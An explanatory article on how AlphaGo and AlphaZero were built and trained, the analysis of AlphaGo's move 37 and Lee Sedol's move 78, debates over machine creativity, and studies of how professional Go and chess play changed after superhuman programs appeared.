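# Chess and Go knowledge found inside AlphaGo and AlphaZero after training

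## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero were built, and what their designers left to training

AlphaGo and AlphaZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google. AlphaGo plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In October 2015, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. DeepMind puts the audience for that match at more than 200 million people in *AlphaGo*, its short history of the program. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, applies a single learning method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It beat champion chess and shogi programs.

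AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned their strategy in training and store it as millions of numbers that nobody at DeepMind wrote. Go players first saw this strategy in surprising moves, especially move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. Researchers later examined AlphaZero's network to find out whether it contains the ideas that human players have names for, when in training those ideas appeared, and whether it contains anything that humans lack. Their findings are interesting only to the extent that the designers didn't supply the knowledge themselves, and the designers supplied less to AlphaZero than to AlphaGo.

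### Hand-written and learned evaluation

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves. In Go, the figures are about 250 and 150. No computer can follow every line of play to the end, so a program has to stop partway and judge the position it has reached. It does this with an evaluation function, which returns a number for how good the position is for one side.

For decades programmers wrote chess evaluation functions by hand. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, added up the values of roughly 8,000 patterns, ranging from a particular piece on a particular square to elaborate arrangements of rooks and pawns on a file. Its engineers created and tuned the large majority of these themselves, and grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Stockfish, the open-source chess engine that AlphaZero later played,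 had much the same anatomy in 2016. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write its evaluation as a weighted sum:

$$v(s, w) = \phi(s)^{\top} w$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the position $s$, such as material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and possession of both bishops, and $w$ is the list of weights, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Because humans named each term in the sum, a person can see how this version of Stockfish (Stockfish 8) values the bishop pair by finding that term in the source code. Its play is less transparent than its evaluation, since it searches 70 million positions a second and finds tactics that no single term describes.

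AlphaZero has no such sum. A neural network does the judging, and training sets its weights.

### From a position to a policy and a value

A neural network of this kind is a long series of simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is the position, encoded as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the squares that hold the player's own pawns, another marking those that hold the player's own knights, and so on. The steps are grouped into layers. The first layer turns the grids into a new stack of numbers, and each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it. The numbers a layer produces for a given position are called its activations.

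McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the chess network in detail. It has 20 layers, and each produces 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 16,384 activations in all. From the second layer on, each has the form

$$z^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z^{l-1} + g^{l}(z^{l-1})\big)$$

The layer, called a residual block, copies the previous activations $z^{l-1}$, adds a correction $g^{l}$, and sets any negative values to zero (ReLU). The correction comes from two convolutions, each of which computes new numbers for a square from the 3 × 3 patch around it. One convolution therefore carries information only one square in each direction, so a rook on one edge of the board can affect the numbers for the far edge only after several layers.

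After the twentieth layer, the network splits into two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability before any lookahead, and this probability is called the move's prior. The value output is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's result from the position. The first AlphaGo had a separate policy network and value network, and those names are still used for the two parts of the later combined network.

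No designer assigned a meaning to any of the 16,384 numbers in between. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether one of them, or some combination, tracks king safety.

### Tree search

Both outputs guide a lookahead procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves. For each branch, it stores the prior $P$, the number of visits $N$, and the mean evaluation $Q$ of the positions reached through it.

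1. **Select.** From the current position the program follows, at each step, the move with the highest $Q + U$, where

$$U = c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{total visits to all moves here}}}{1 + N}$$

2. **Expand.** On reaching a position outside the tree, the program adds it, and the policy network supplies a prior for each legal move there.
3. **Evaluate.** The value network estimates who will win. AlphaGo also finished the game from that point with a fast, crude move-picker (a rollout) and averaged the two verdicts. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped the rollouts.
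4. **Back up.** The program carries the evaluation back along the path, raises each visit count by one and recomputes each mean.

After many such simulations (800 per move in AlphaZero's training), the program has a visit count for each legal move. In a match, it plays the most visited move.

A low prior delays the search from trying a move but doesn't rule the move out. Take $c = 5$, the setting DeepMind used for AlphaGo, and suppose the search has made 100 visits from the current position. The favourite has a prior of 0.5, 80 visits and a mean evaluation of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.41. An untried move with a prior of 0.01 and an evaluation that counts as zero scores 5 × 0.01 × 10/1 = 0.50, so the next simulation goes to it. The search then visits that move more if the evaluation is high, and returns to the favourite if it is low. With a prior of 0.001, the same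 move would have scored 0.05, and the search would have tried it much later.

Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which assumes the best reply at every turn and skips lines that provably cannot matter, along with many chess-specific rules for which lines to cut or extend. Silver and colleagues point out that this method passes the largest evaluation error up to the top of the tree, while the averaging in AlphaZero's search lets errors partly cancel. AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish, so it depended far more on the network to choose which lines to examine. Because AlphaZero used the network and search together, any one good move may come from either or from a mixture of the two.

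### Self-play

AlphaZero's training data are games that it plays against itself. The weights start at random, so the first games are close to random too. For every position the program stores the share of visits that the search gave each move, written $\pi$, and, once the game is over, the result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce this loss, a number that measures how wrong the network was:

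$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the difference between the predicted value $v$ and the game's result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities $p$ match the search's visit shares. The third keeps the weights small ($c$ is a different constant from the one in the search). A search usually finds better moves than the raw priors do, so each update moves the network towards slightly stronger play, and the next search starts from better priors. The only training signal from outside the network and its search is the result of each finished game, which the rules determine.

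A training step is one update of the network's weights, and researchers count steps to record when the network learned something. DeepMind's 2017 chess run took 700,000 steps, each using 4,096 positions. It lasted about nine hours, during which 5,000 specialised processors generated about 44 million games. McGrath and colleagues trained for a million steps and saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every thousand steps.

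### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The first AlphaGo learned initially from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games on an internet Go server, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of the network through self-play, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Finally, they trained a value network to predict the winner from 30 million further positions, each taken from a separate self-play game. An earlier attempt using whole human games had failed because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to evaluate new positions.

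The network trained to imitate humans provided better priors for AlphaGo's search than its stronger self-play copy. The team suggested this was because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, while the copy had narrowed its choices to a single best move. AlphaGo's prior for a move was therefore roughly an estimate of how likely a strong human was to play it, which matters for interpreting AlphaGo's moves.

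AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the program started from random weights and, after three days of self-play, beat the version that had beaten Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did (54.3% against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training. This result led the team to suggest that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

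| Program | Date | Learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Human games, then self-play | Beat European champion Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | A similar method with larger networks | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Human games, then AlphaGo Zero's training method | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Self-play only | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0; a larger version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
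| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Self-play only | Chess: 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish. Shogi: 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo. Go: 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

On the Elo scale of playing strength, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has a 75% chance of winning. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Fan at 3,144, AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, AlphaGo Master at 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185.

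"AlphaZero" refers to a method more than to a single player. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Anything researchers find in the chess network therefore has to be shown separately for the Go network.

### What the designers specified

DeepMind gives a short list of the game knowledge that AlphaZero received. The search used the complete rules to generate legal moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. The network's input and output matched the shape of the board. For chess, the input was a stack of 119 grids. Each of the last eight positions had twelve grids for the two sides' pieces and two for repetitions, and seven more grids covered the side to move, castling rights and move counters. The designers scaled the random noise that kept self-play varied to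 the typical number of legal moves, and they counted games that ran past a maximum length as draws. They also chose the network's architecture, the loss, the search procedure and its settings, which any such system needs.

The designers supplied no opening book, table of solved endgames, strategic principles or piece values. The grid for queens has the same form as the grid for pawns, and nothing in either indicates that a queen is worth more. A queen's value follows in principle from the rules for how it moves, but the network had to learn that value from game results.

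The designers' choices made some patterns easier to learn than others, though none of these choices amounts to advice on how to play. Convolutions work on small neighbourhoods, which suits Go because the central notion of a liberty (an empty point next to a group of stones) concerns adjacent points. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the design suits chess less well, because chess has long-range pieces and pawns that move in only one direction. The Go programs had a further advantage, since AlphaGo Zero's training used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry.

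AlphaGo learned from human games and also had hand-made inputs. Its 48 input grids included counts of liberties, the number of stones a move would capture, and whether a move would succeed in a ladder (a running sequence of threats to capture that can cross the whole board). Another input, "sensibleness", marked legal moves that do not fill the player's own eyes, the enclosed points that keep a group alive. The rollouts used tens of thousands of small stone patterns with weights fitted to human games. The hand-made inputs may have mattered less than the human games. Silver and colleagues report that the policy network still predicted 55.7% of human moves when given only the raw board and move history, against 57.0% with all the inputs. AlphaGo had no opening book, and its evaluation came from training. But because it trained on human games, imitation would be the obvious explanation for any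 familiar Go idea found inside its network.

Researchers have looked for human concepts mainly in AlphaZero, largely because it trained without human games. McGrath and colleagues observe that earlier networks with humanly recognisable contents had all learned from human-made data, which might explain the resemblance. AlphaZero's chess network learned from no human games, yet played above human level when paired with search. They studied the network without the search. At about the same time, another group analysed an AlphaZero program for Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, in a similar way. Researchers have also studied open programs of the same general design, such as Leela Chess Zero for chess and KataGo for Go, whose weights anyone can download.

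Most of what is publicly known about AlphaGo's own knowledge comes from its games and from search statistics that DeepMind published for individual positions. For one move in an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues show the priors, evaluations, visit counts and the continuation the search predicted. Fan Hui played a different reply, but said in his commentary afterwards that he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted.

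## Move 37 and what made it a move no human would play

AlphaGo made its best-known move in Seoul on 10 March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Lee, playing White, had just placed a stone on the fourth line from the right edge. AlphaGo replied on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's stone. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake. Google later estimated that a human would have played it one time in 10,000. This estimate doesn't measure whether the move was good, new or creative.

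### The fifth-line shoulder hit

Go players call this kind of move a shoulder hit. The player places a stone diagonally against an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre, to stop the opponent from expanding in that direction. The opponent usually extends along the side in reply, so the player gives up territory near the edge in return for influence, the effect that stones have on the open area around them.

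Players normally make this trade against a stone on the third line. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, repeat the traditional saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory, and the second brings only defeat. A row of stones on the third line encloses two points of territory per stone, while a row on the fourth encloses three. By hitting a fourth-line stone from the fifth line, AlphaGo offered Lee the larger amount. Baker and Fan, discussing a different AlphaGo game, explain that players tend to avoid such exchanges because the loss is definite and the profit uncertain.

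Michael Redmond, a 9 dan professional (the highest rank), was commentating for DeepMind's broadcast. A Go player who watched it recalls, in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, that Redmond put the stone on his display board and then moved it elsewhere, assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written between the second and third games, also reports that Redmond suspected a transmission error. He suggested a "more normal move" lower on the right side, to support Black's stones there. The blogger at first thought AlphaGo's move was a beginner's, because it let White firm up the whole right side.

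Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, called move 37 "not a human move". *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) takes its account of the game from Cade Metz's reporting in Wired. Metz described AlphaGo as abandoning a group of stones on the lower half of the board to play elsewhere, though he allowed that the move might have made sense in another situation. Lee left his chair with his clock running and took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply.

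Lee defended towards the top instead of firming up the right side, and late in the game AlphaGo forced his boundary on the right back from the fourth line to the second. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, links the shoulder hit to two earlier unusual moves. At move 15 AlphaGo had made a threat that professionals usually save for much later, and at move 29 it had added another stone there. In Kierulf's view, move 37 made the whole arrangement work.

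### The source of "one in ten thousand"

Google wrote in a blog post after the match that, "based on our data", Move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The post doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure is very probably the move's prior from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned from human games to estimate how likely a human was to play a given move.

On that reading, the "human" in the estimate is a strong player on the internet server that supplied the training games, not specifically a champion like Lee. By move 37 nearly every Go game has reached a position that no earlier game contained, so the estimate came from generalising across similar-looking positions, not from counting 10,000 occurrences of this one. Silver and colleagues measured 57% accuracy for the moves the network rated most likely, but that is little evidence of whether moves rated at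 1 in 10,000 turn up that often. The figure is best treated as a rough indication that the move was very unlikely.

The estimate of about one in 10,000 is also less unusual than it sounds, because most legal moves in Go are pointless and strong players never consider them. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so a player choosing at random would have picked AlphaGo's point roughly one time in 325, about 30 times as often as the network estimated a human would. But suppose the network gave 99% of its probability to 25 sensible moves. The other 300 would share the remaining 1%, an average of about 1 in 30,000 each. Plenty of terrible moves must have had priors as low as move 37's. Move 37 stood out because a very strong program went on to choose it.

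Google DeepMind now calls Move 37 pivotal and creative, and says it had a "1 in 10,000 chance of being used", without the words "by a human". This wording makes it easier to mistake the figure for a measure of brilliance, or for the chance that AlphaGo itself would play the move.

KataGo's main developer reports in *what was so great about move 37* that a recent KataGo network gives the same move a prior of about 25% before any search, about 2,500 times Google's figure. The move is improbable only relative to human play, which AlphaGo's prior reflected. KataGo's network learned mostly from self-play, so its prior reflects what strong programs choose.

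### How the search could choose it

AlphaGo's search could depart from the human prior. It ranked moves by $Q + U$, where $Q$ was a move's average evaluation and $U$ was a bonus that was proportional to the prior and shrank with each visit to the move. The bonus also grew as the search visited other moves, so a neglected move slowly became more attractive.

The following numbers are an illustration, not data from the game. Take a multiplier of 5 for the bonus, as before, and count an untried move's evaluation as zero. The favourite has a prior of 0.5 and an average evaluation of 0.10, and has received 96% of the visits so far. A rare move has a prior of 0.0001 and no visits. When the search finally tries it, the evaluations come back at 0.20 and stay there. Leaving all other moves aside, the scores develop like this:

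| Total visits | Favourite's score | Rare move's score | Next simulation goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.1130 | 0.1000 | The favourite |
| 50,000 | 0.1116 | 0.1118 | The rare move, for the first time |
| 50,001 | 0.1116 | 0.2559 | The rare move again |
| About 98,000 | 0.1163 | 0.2000 | The rare move, now the most visited |

At 50,000 visits the rare move's bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × √50,000, or 0.1118, which just exceeds the favourite's total, so the search tries the rare move. After one good evaluation, the move's average evaluation alone beats the favourite's score, so the search keeps choosing it even though the bonus halves after the first visit and is negligible after a hundred. After about 48,000 more simulations it has the most visits, and AlphaGo plays the most visited move.

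If the first evaluation had been 0.00, the rare move's score would have dropped to about 0.056, and the search would not have tried it again until roughly 180,000 visits. A stronger favourite would also delay the first try of the rare move, to around 650,000 visits if the favourite's average were 0.40.

AlphaGo had time to run 98,000 simulations for a single move. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second. At that speed, the simulations would take about ten seconds, and AlphaGo had spent more than a minute on each move in the first game.

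Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, concludes that the move must have had a very high evaluation to overcome a very low prior. She attributes that evaluation to self-play, because the value network had learned from self-play games, while the priors and rollouts came from human games. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because, as Bailey accepts, rollouts played with human-like moves could also have ended well for Black. She adds that an AlphaGo retrained from scratch might never have learned to value the move, since its self-play might not have explored similar positions.

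### New to Go, or new to the people watching?

A low prior isn't evidence that nobody had played such a move before, because the network estimated probabilities without searching the records of past games. Almost any move in the middle of a Go game is new in the narrow sense that the position is new, so the claim that nobody had played such a move is interesting only if it concerns the type of move.

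Move 37 was new to the experts who saw it, but there is little evidence on whether it was new to Go. In his commentary on the fifth game in *Challenge Match*, Fan names Go Seigen, a master who died in 2014, as one of the few professionals who put great emphasis on the centre. This shows that an eminent player valued the centre highly before AlphaGo, but not that anyone had played a fifth-line shoulder hit in a comparable position.

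### How good the move was

Later and stronger programs rate the move highly. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, whose top choice was to make one other exchange first and then play the same move. In a discussion of the move, KataGo's developer says both players had other options of about equal value. A less expert contributor calls the move very good but not optimal, which fits AI Sensei's result.

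The developer also reports that KataGo's evaluation barely changes at move 37 or over the next two or three moves. A program's evaluation of a position already allows for the best move available, so only a mistake changes it much. The flat evaluation therefore supports the claim that move 37 was sound. It also counts against the claim that the move decided the game, as does the developer's judgement that Lee's reply was fine.

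Move 37 is often said to have decided the game. The British Go Association's match report said it was apparently the turning point, and ten years later the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun wrote that a move first dismissed as AlphaGo's mistake had settled the game. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, posted within days of the game, disputed this, citing an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37. The post gives more weight to the psychological blow and to time pressure, since Lee had to play the last quarter of the game in one-minute periods and seemed to stumble for lack of time.

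Lee's and AlphaGo's assessments of the game were closer to each other than to that commentary. Lee said afterwards that he never felt he was leading. According to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Hassabis said that AlphaGo was confident of winning from the midway point, while the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. AlphaGo's confidence isn't independent evidence, because it came from the same evaluations that had selected the move. KataGo's analysis is better evidence because KataGo is a later program that was trained separately.

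### Lee's move 78

Lee also lost the third game, and with it the match. In the fourth, on 13 March, AlphaGo had built a large framework in the centre when Lee, again playing White, wedged a stone into it with move 78. AlphaGo's play then deteriorated, and it eventually resigned. Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported that Lee's win denied the program a clean sweep. Google's blog post gave move 78 odds of 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37.

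Low odds of a human playing a move don't necessarily make it strong. Move 78 also had low odds, but commentators who studied it doubted that it worked. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by the next day Redmond was convinced the move "didn't actually work". A contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) noted that two professionals commentating for the American Go Association couldn't make the move, a wedge, succeed against correct answers. The same contributor had heard that Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, called it divine. These views are compatible if Lee was already behind and had no sound way to win. Another player in the same thread defended the wedge as the best move available and the one most likely to draw a mistake from AlphaGo.

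The selection rule may partly explain why AlphaGo was poorly prepared. In its search, the program uses the policy network's priors for its opponent's moves as well as its own. A prior of 0.0001 on the wedge would have delayed searching that move closely, so AlphaGo could have entered the position without examining the danger. Hassabis told BBC radio that the program had given Lee's move a vanishingly small probability.

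This can't be the whole explanation. Once Lee had placed the stone, the move's prior no longer mattered, and AlphaGo could search from the actual position. It still answered badly, so it must have misjudged what came next. Garlock reports that DeepMind's team was still trying to understand the mistake the next morning. Fan Hui later studied AlphaGo's data and described the program as confused in that game. This may be an example of a general weakness that KataGo's developer has described. He says Go programs of this kind are extremely good at weighing many reasonable options, but weakest at long, sharp sequences in which one wrong step loses everything. He says professionals still occasionally outcalculate the best programs in such positions.

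Move 37 was played in the type of position that suits the programs. The developer sees no critical tactics around it. The likely sequences and the shapes they produce are easy to see, but it is hard to judge whether those shapes will help over the next 50 to 100 moves.

### Whether the move was creative

Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities until move 37 changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." One could reply that AlphaGo did calculate probabilities and that its search fully explains the move. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Beyond the AI paradox* sets out both positions, describing the second as the view that an algorithm designed to maximise its chances of winning simply produced an unexpected move. Bailey would call the move creative, provided that creativity can mean sampling from probability distributions.

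The philosopher Marta Halina gives the most developed answer in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021). She starts from Margaret Boden's definition of a creative product as novel, surprising and valuable, and accepts that AlphaGo's play qualifies. She then examines the process behind it, using the standards psychologists apply to animals. In one common test, a raven sees food hanging from a perch on a long string. Some ravens haul it up on the first trial by repeatedly pulling up a length of string and standing on the slack. Researchers who credit such a bird with insight suppose that it ran through the steps mentally before acting and understood general properties of objects that apply well beyond the task.

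Halina argues that AlphaGo can explore the consequences of a move before playing it but cannot apply what it has learned beyond standard Go. It explores moves through tree search, and a bonus in the search leads it to consider moves to which the policy network gives a low probability. But AlphaGo cannot adjust to a variant such as Tibetan Go, which awards extra points to a player who occupies all four corner points, while a human can do so at once.

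Halina and the sceptic agree about how AlphaGo found the move, but Halina treats the search as part of the case for creativity and the sceptic treats it as the case against. The sceptic must also assume that a process we can fully describe can't be creative, which would rule out human creativity too if neuroscience ever fully described it.

AlphaGo's practice makes it harder to call move 37 an insight. Halina quotes a definition of insight as the sudden appearance of a complete solution "without trial and error", and animal researchers take care to choose problems that their subjects have never met. AlphaGo had learned by trial and error over millions of games against itself. The exact position at move 37 was new to it, but positions in which a high stone paid off may not have been. KataGo's 25% prior for the move adds to the difficulty, because it shows that a network with enough self-play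 can propose the move without lookahead. AlphaGo may have needed its search mainly to overcome priors learned from humans.

Halina makes the larger claim that AlphaGo showed "transformational creativity", Boden's term for changing the set of ideas within which people think about a problem. She compares relying on Go proverbs to functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In the classic experiment, people must fix a lit candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks, and few realise that the box can serve as a shelf. Similarly, players who have long relied on a rule about which lines to avoid may stop seeing the exceptions. Halina's claim about creativity concerns AlphaGo's style as a whole and what people did with it afterwards, so it depends on much more than one move.

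Lee later reinterpreted his remark. In a documentary that Halina quotes, he said AlphaGo had shown that moves people thought creative were in fact conventional. KataGo's developer sees no sharp boundary between the programs' intuition and that of top professionals. Top professionals also find moves by intuition that strong amateurs would never consider, and he thinks the programs just have more of that intuition.

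Whether both famous moves meet Boden's definition depends on what "valuable" means. If a valuable move must be sound, move 37 qualifies, as one of several good choices, but move 78, Lee's wedge, probably doesn't. If a move only has to work against the opponent at the board, move 78 easily qualifies, because it won Lee the game.

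## New strategies seen in the games, and what human players adopted

Move 37 occurred in only one game, but AlphaGo and AlphaZero also made some choices in game after game, and human players could copy those. At first players had only the game records to learn from. From late 2017 they could also run strong open programs at home and get an evaluation of any position.

### The early 3-3 invasion

Corner territory takes the fewest stones to surround in Go, because the edges of the board already close off two sides. Players often claim a corner with a stone on the star point, four lines in from each edge. That stone faces the centre and leaves a gap beneath it, so an opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, three lines in from each edge. The defender blocks, the invader extends along the edge, and the invader usually ends up with a small living group in the corner, worth about ten points and shut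 in by a wall of the defender's stones.

Every serious player knew this sequence, but teachers discouraged it in the opening. On a nearly empty board, the wall can help in almost any later fight, while the corner will never be worth much more than its ten points. The standard advice was to wait until nearby stones had made the wall less useful.

AlphaGo's later versions invaded the corner within the first few moves and played a shorter sequence there. In the older sequence, the invader added two moves on the second line, which enlarged the corner a little but let the defender repair the wall in reply. AlphaGo omitted those moves, leaving the wall with its weak points, and used its next turn elsewhere on the board.

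AlphaGo gave up territory for influence with move 37, but took territory at the expense of influence with the early 3-3 invasion. Move 37 therefore did not reflect a general preference for the centre.

The invasion is now common. Kim (2026), reporting for the Korean news agency Newspim, calls it AI's signature technique. One of its continuations runs to more than 50 moves. Professionals call this continuation the "AlphaGo joseki" (a joseki is a standard corner sequence), according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) uses the Chinese name, Mi's flying dagger, after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting.

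### AlphaZero's attacking chess

*Game Changer* (2019), by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, is the fullest account of AlphaZero's chess style. The patterns they describe include advancing the rook's pawn (the pawn at the edge of the board) towards the enemy king, and sacrificing material to make the remaining pieces more active, so that they can reach more squares and attack more targets.

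A rook's pawn that reaches the sixth rank in front of a castled king takes away one of the king's escape squares and is hard to dislodge. It remains a problem in the endgame, when the defender still has to guard against mate on the back rank. But the advance takes several moves and weakens the attacker's own king position, so human players had tended to save it for positions where an attack was already under way.

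In one of the ten games DeepMind published in 2017, AlphaZero sacrificed a knight and advanced its rook's pawn within a few moves. Playing White against Stockfish, it gave up a pawn on move 7 in a gambit that human masters already knew. By move 15 it had a knight on h6, deep in Black's king position, and after move 18 only the bishop on c1 protected that knight. Stockfish then pushed a pawn to g5, which blocked the bishop's diagonal. AlphaZero left the knight there and moved a rook to the e-file. Black's king took the knight, and AlphaZero advanced its rook's pawn to h4.

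AlphaZero was now a knight and a pawn down. But its pawn on h4 attacked Black's pawn on g5, which couldn't capture it without opening the diagonal between AlphaZero's bishop and Black's king. AlphaZero also brought its pieces into play faster. By move 22 its queen, both rooks and both bishops were active, while Black still had a rook and a knight on their starting squares. The knight didn't move until move 36, and the rook still hadn't moved when AlphaZero captured it on move 39. AlphaZero went on to win.

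Black was well ahead in material for most of this stretch, but two of the pieces counted were inactive. Stockfish, a strong program, failed to refute the sacrifice at a minute a move and lost, though that doesn't prove the sacrifice was sound.

### How much professional Go changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored 5.86 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the win rate after that move and after the human's. The quality score, in percentage points, is

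$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the human's move})$$

Average quality stayed nearly flat for 66 years and then climbed steeply after 2016 and 2017. The team also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database contained. Until 2016, this move came later and later, as expected when the database grows. After that, players began leaving the known sequences earlier.

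A regression that controlled for the player and the move number gives the size of the change. The figures below are differences in quality from an ordinary move before AlphaGo:

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

A gain of 0.60 points per move would add up to about 18 points of win probability over a player's 30 moves in the first 60, if the opponent hadn't improved. The first new move of a game used to be 0.61 points worse for the player than other moves, and afterwards it was still 0.10 points worse. Only the move where a game first departs from recorded games counts as new, and later moves in the same game count as ordinary.

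An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), dates the improvement more closely. It compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020 with the choices of the open program Leela Zero. On average, a professional's move had a win probability 3.5 percentage points lower than the program's choice. That gap barely narrowed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but it narrowed markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero came out and players could see win rates and expected continuations for positions they chose. Professionals doing military service, who had no access to the programs, did not improve.

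Professionals had the creative moves of superhuman AI for a year and a half and hardly improved. This casts doubt on the popular account that those moves made human play better. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, as giving that account. A delayed effect could explain the timing. The players in military service are evidence against that, though they presumably also had less time for Go in general.

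Style began to change earlier than quality. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how far different parts of the board depend on one another. They treated each connected group of stones and each contested area as a node in a network, and gave the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$w(i,j) = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\,\left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

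Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$, and $L_0$ is a length that shrinks as the board fills. To get $\Delta_i$, they added a stone at a random empty point and recorded how much KataGo's ownership forecast for $i$ shifted. The average is over many such stones, so the middle term is large when the forecasts for $i$ and $j$ shift together. The $E$ terms adjust for liberties and area. The team calls the largest eigenvalue of the full weight matrix strategic tension. It is high when one move can affect many groups.

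In a sample of about 150 professional games for each four-year period from 1980 to 2026, tension held steady until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals since 2016 have come close to Leela Zero's level of tension.

Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of the rise in tension with Crazy Stone, an early program that used Monte Carlo tree search. But professionals are unlikely to have been learning from a better player, because programs of that period needed enormous handicaps to beat them. Some of the change probably had human causes, such as a new generation of players. The team argues that general improvement can't explain the rise, since tension falls as players get stronger. But they measured that fall on players ranked from 18 kyu (near-beginner) to 9 dan, and it may not hold among elite professionals.

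### Evidence of adoption in chess

The main study of chess is "AlphaZero Ideas", by the economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta. They treat AlphaZero's appearance as an outside shock and claim to provide "the first causal evidence" that an AI trained without human examples affects how people produce ideas, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022).

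Later chess research cites the study with varying confidence. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites it for the unqualified claim that professionals changed their playing style after the AlphaZero games came out. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) cites it only as having raised "preliminary questions" about whether players had been adopting AlphaZero's ideas. The caution seems right because the open program Leela Chess Zero appeared in 2018, so a later change in human play could have come from AlphaZero's published games or from what players saw when running Leela on their own computers.

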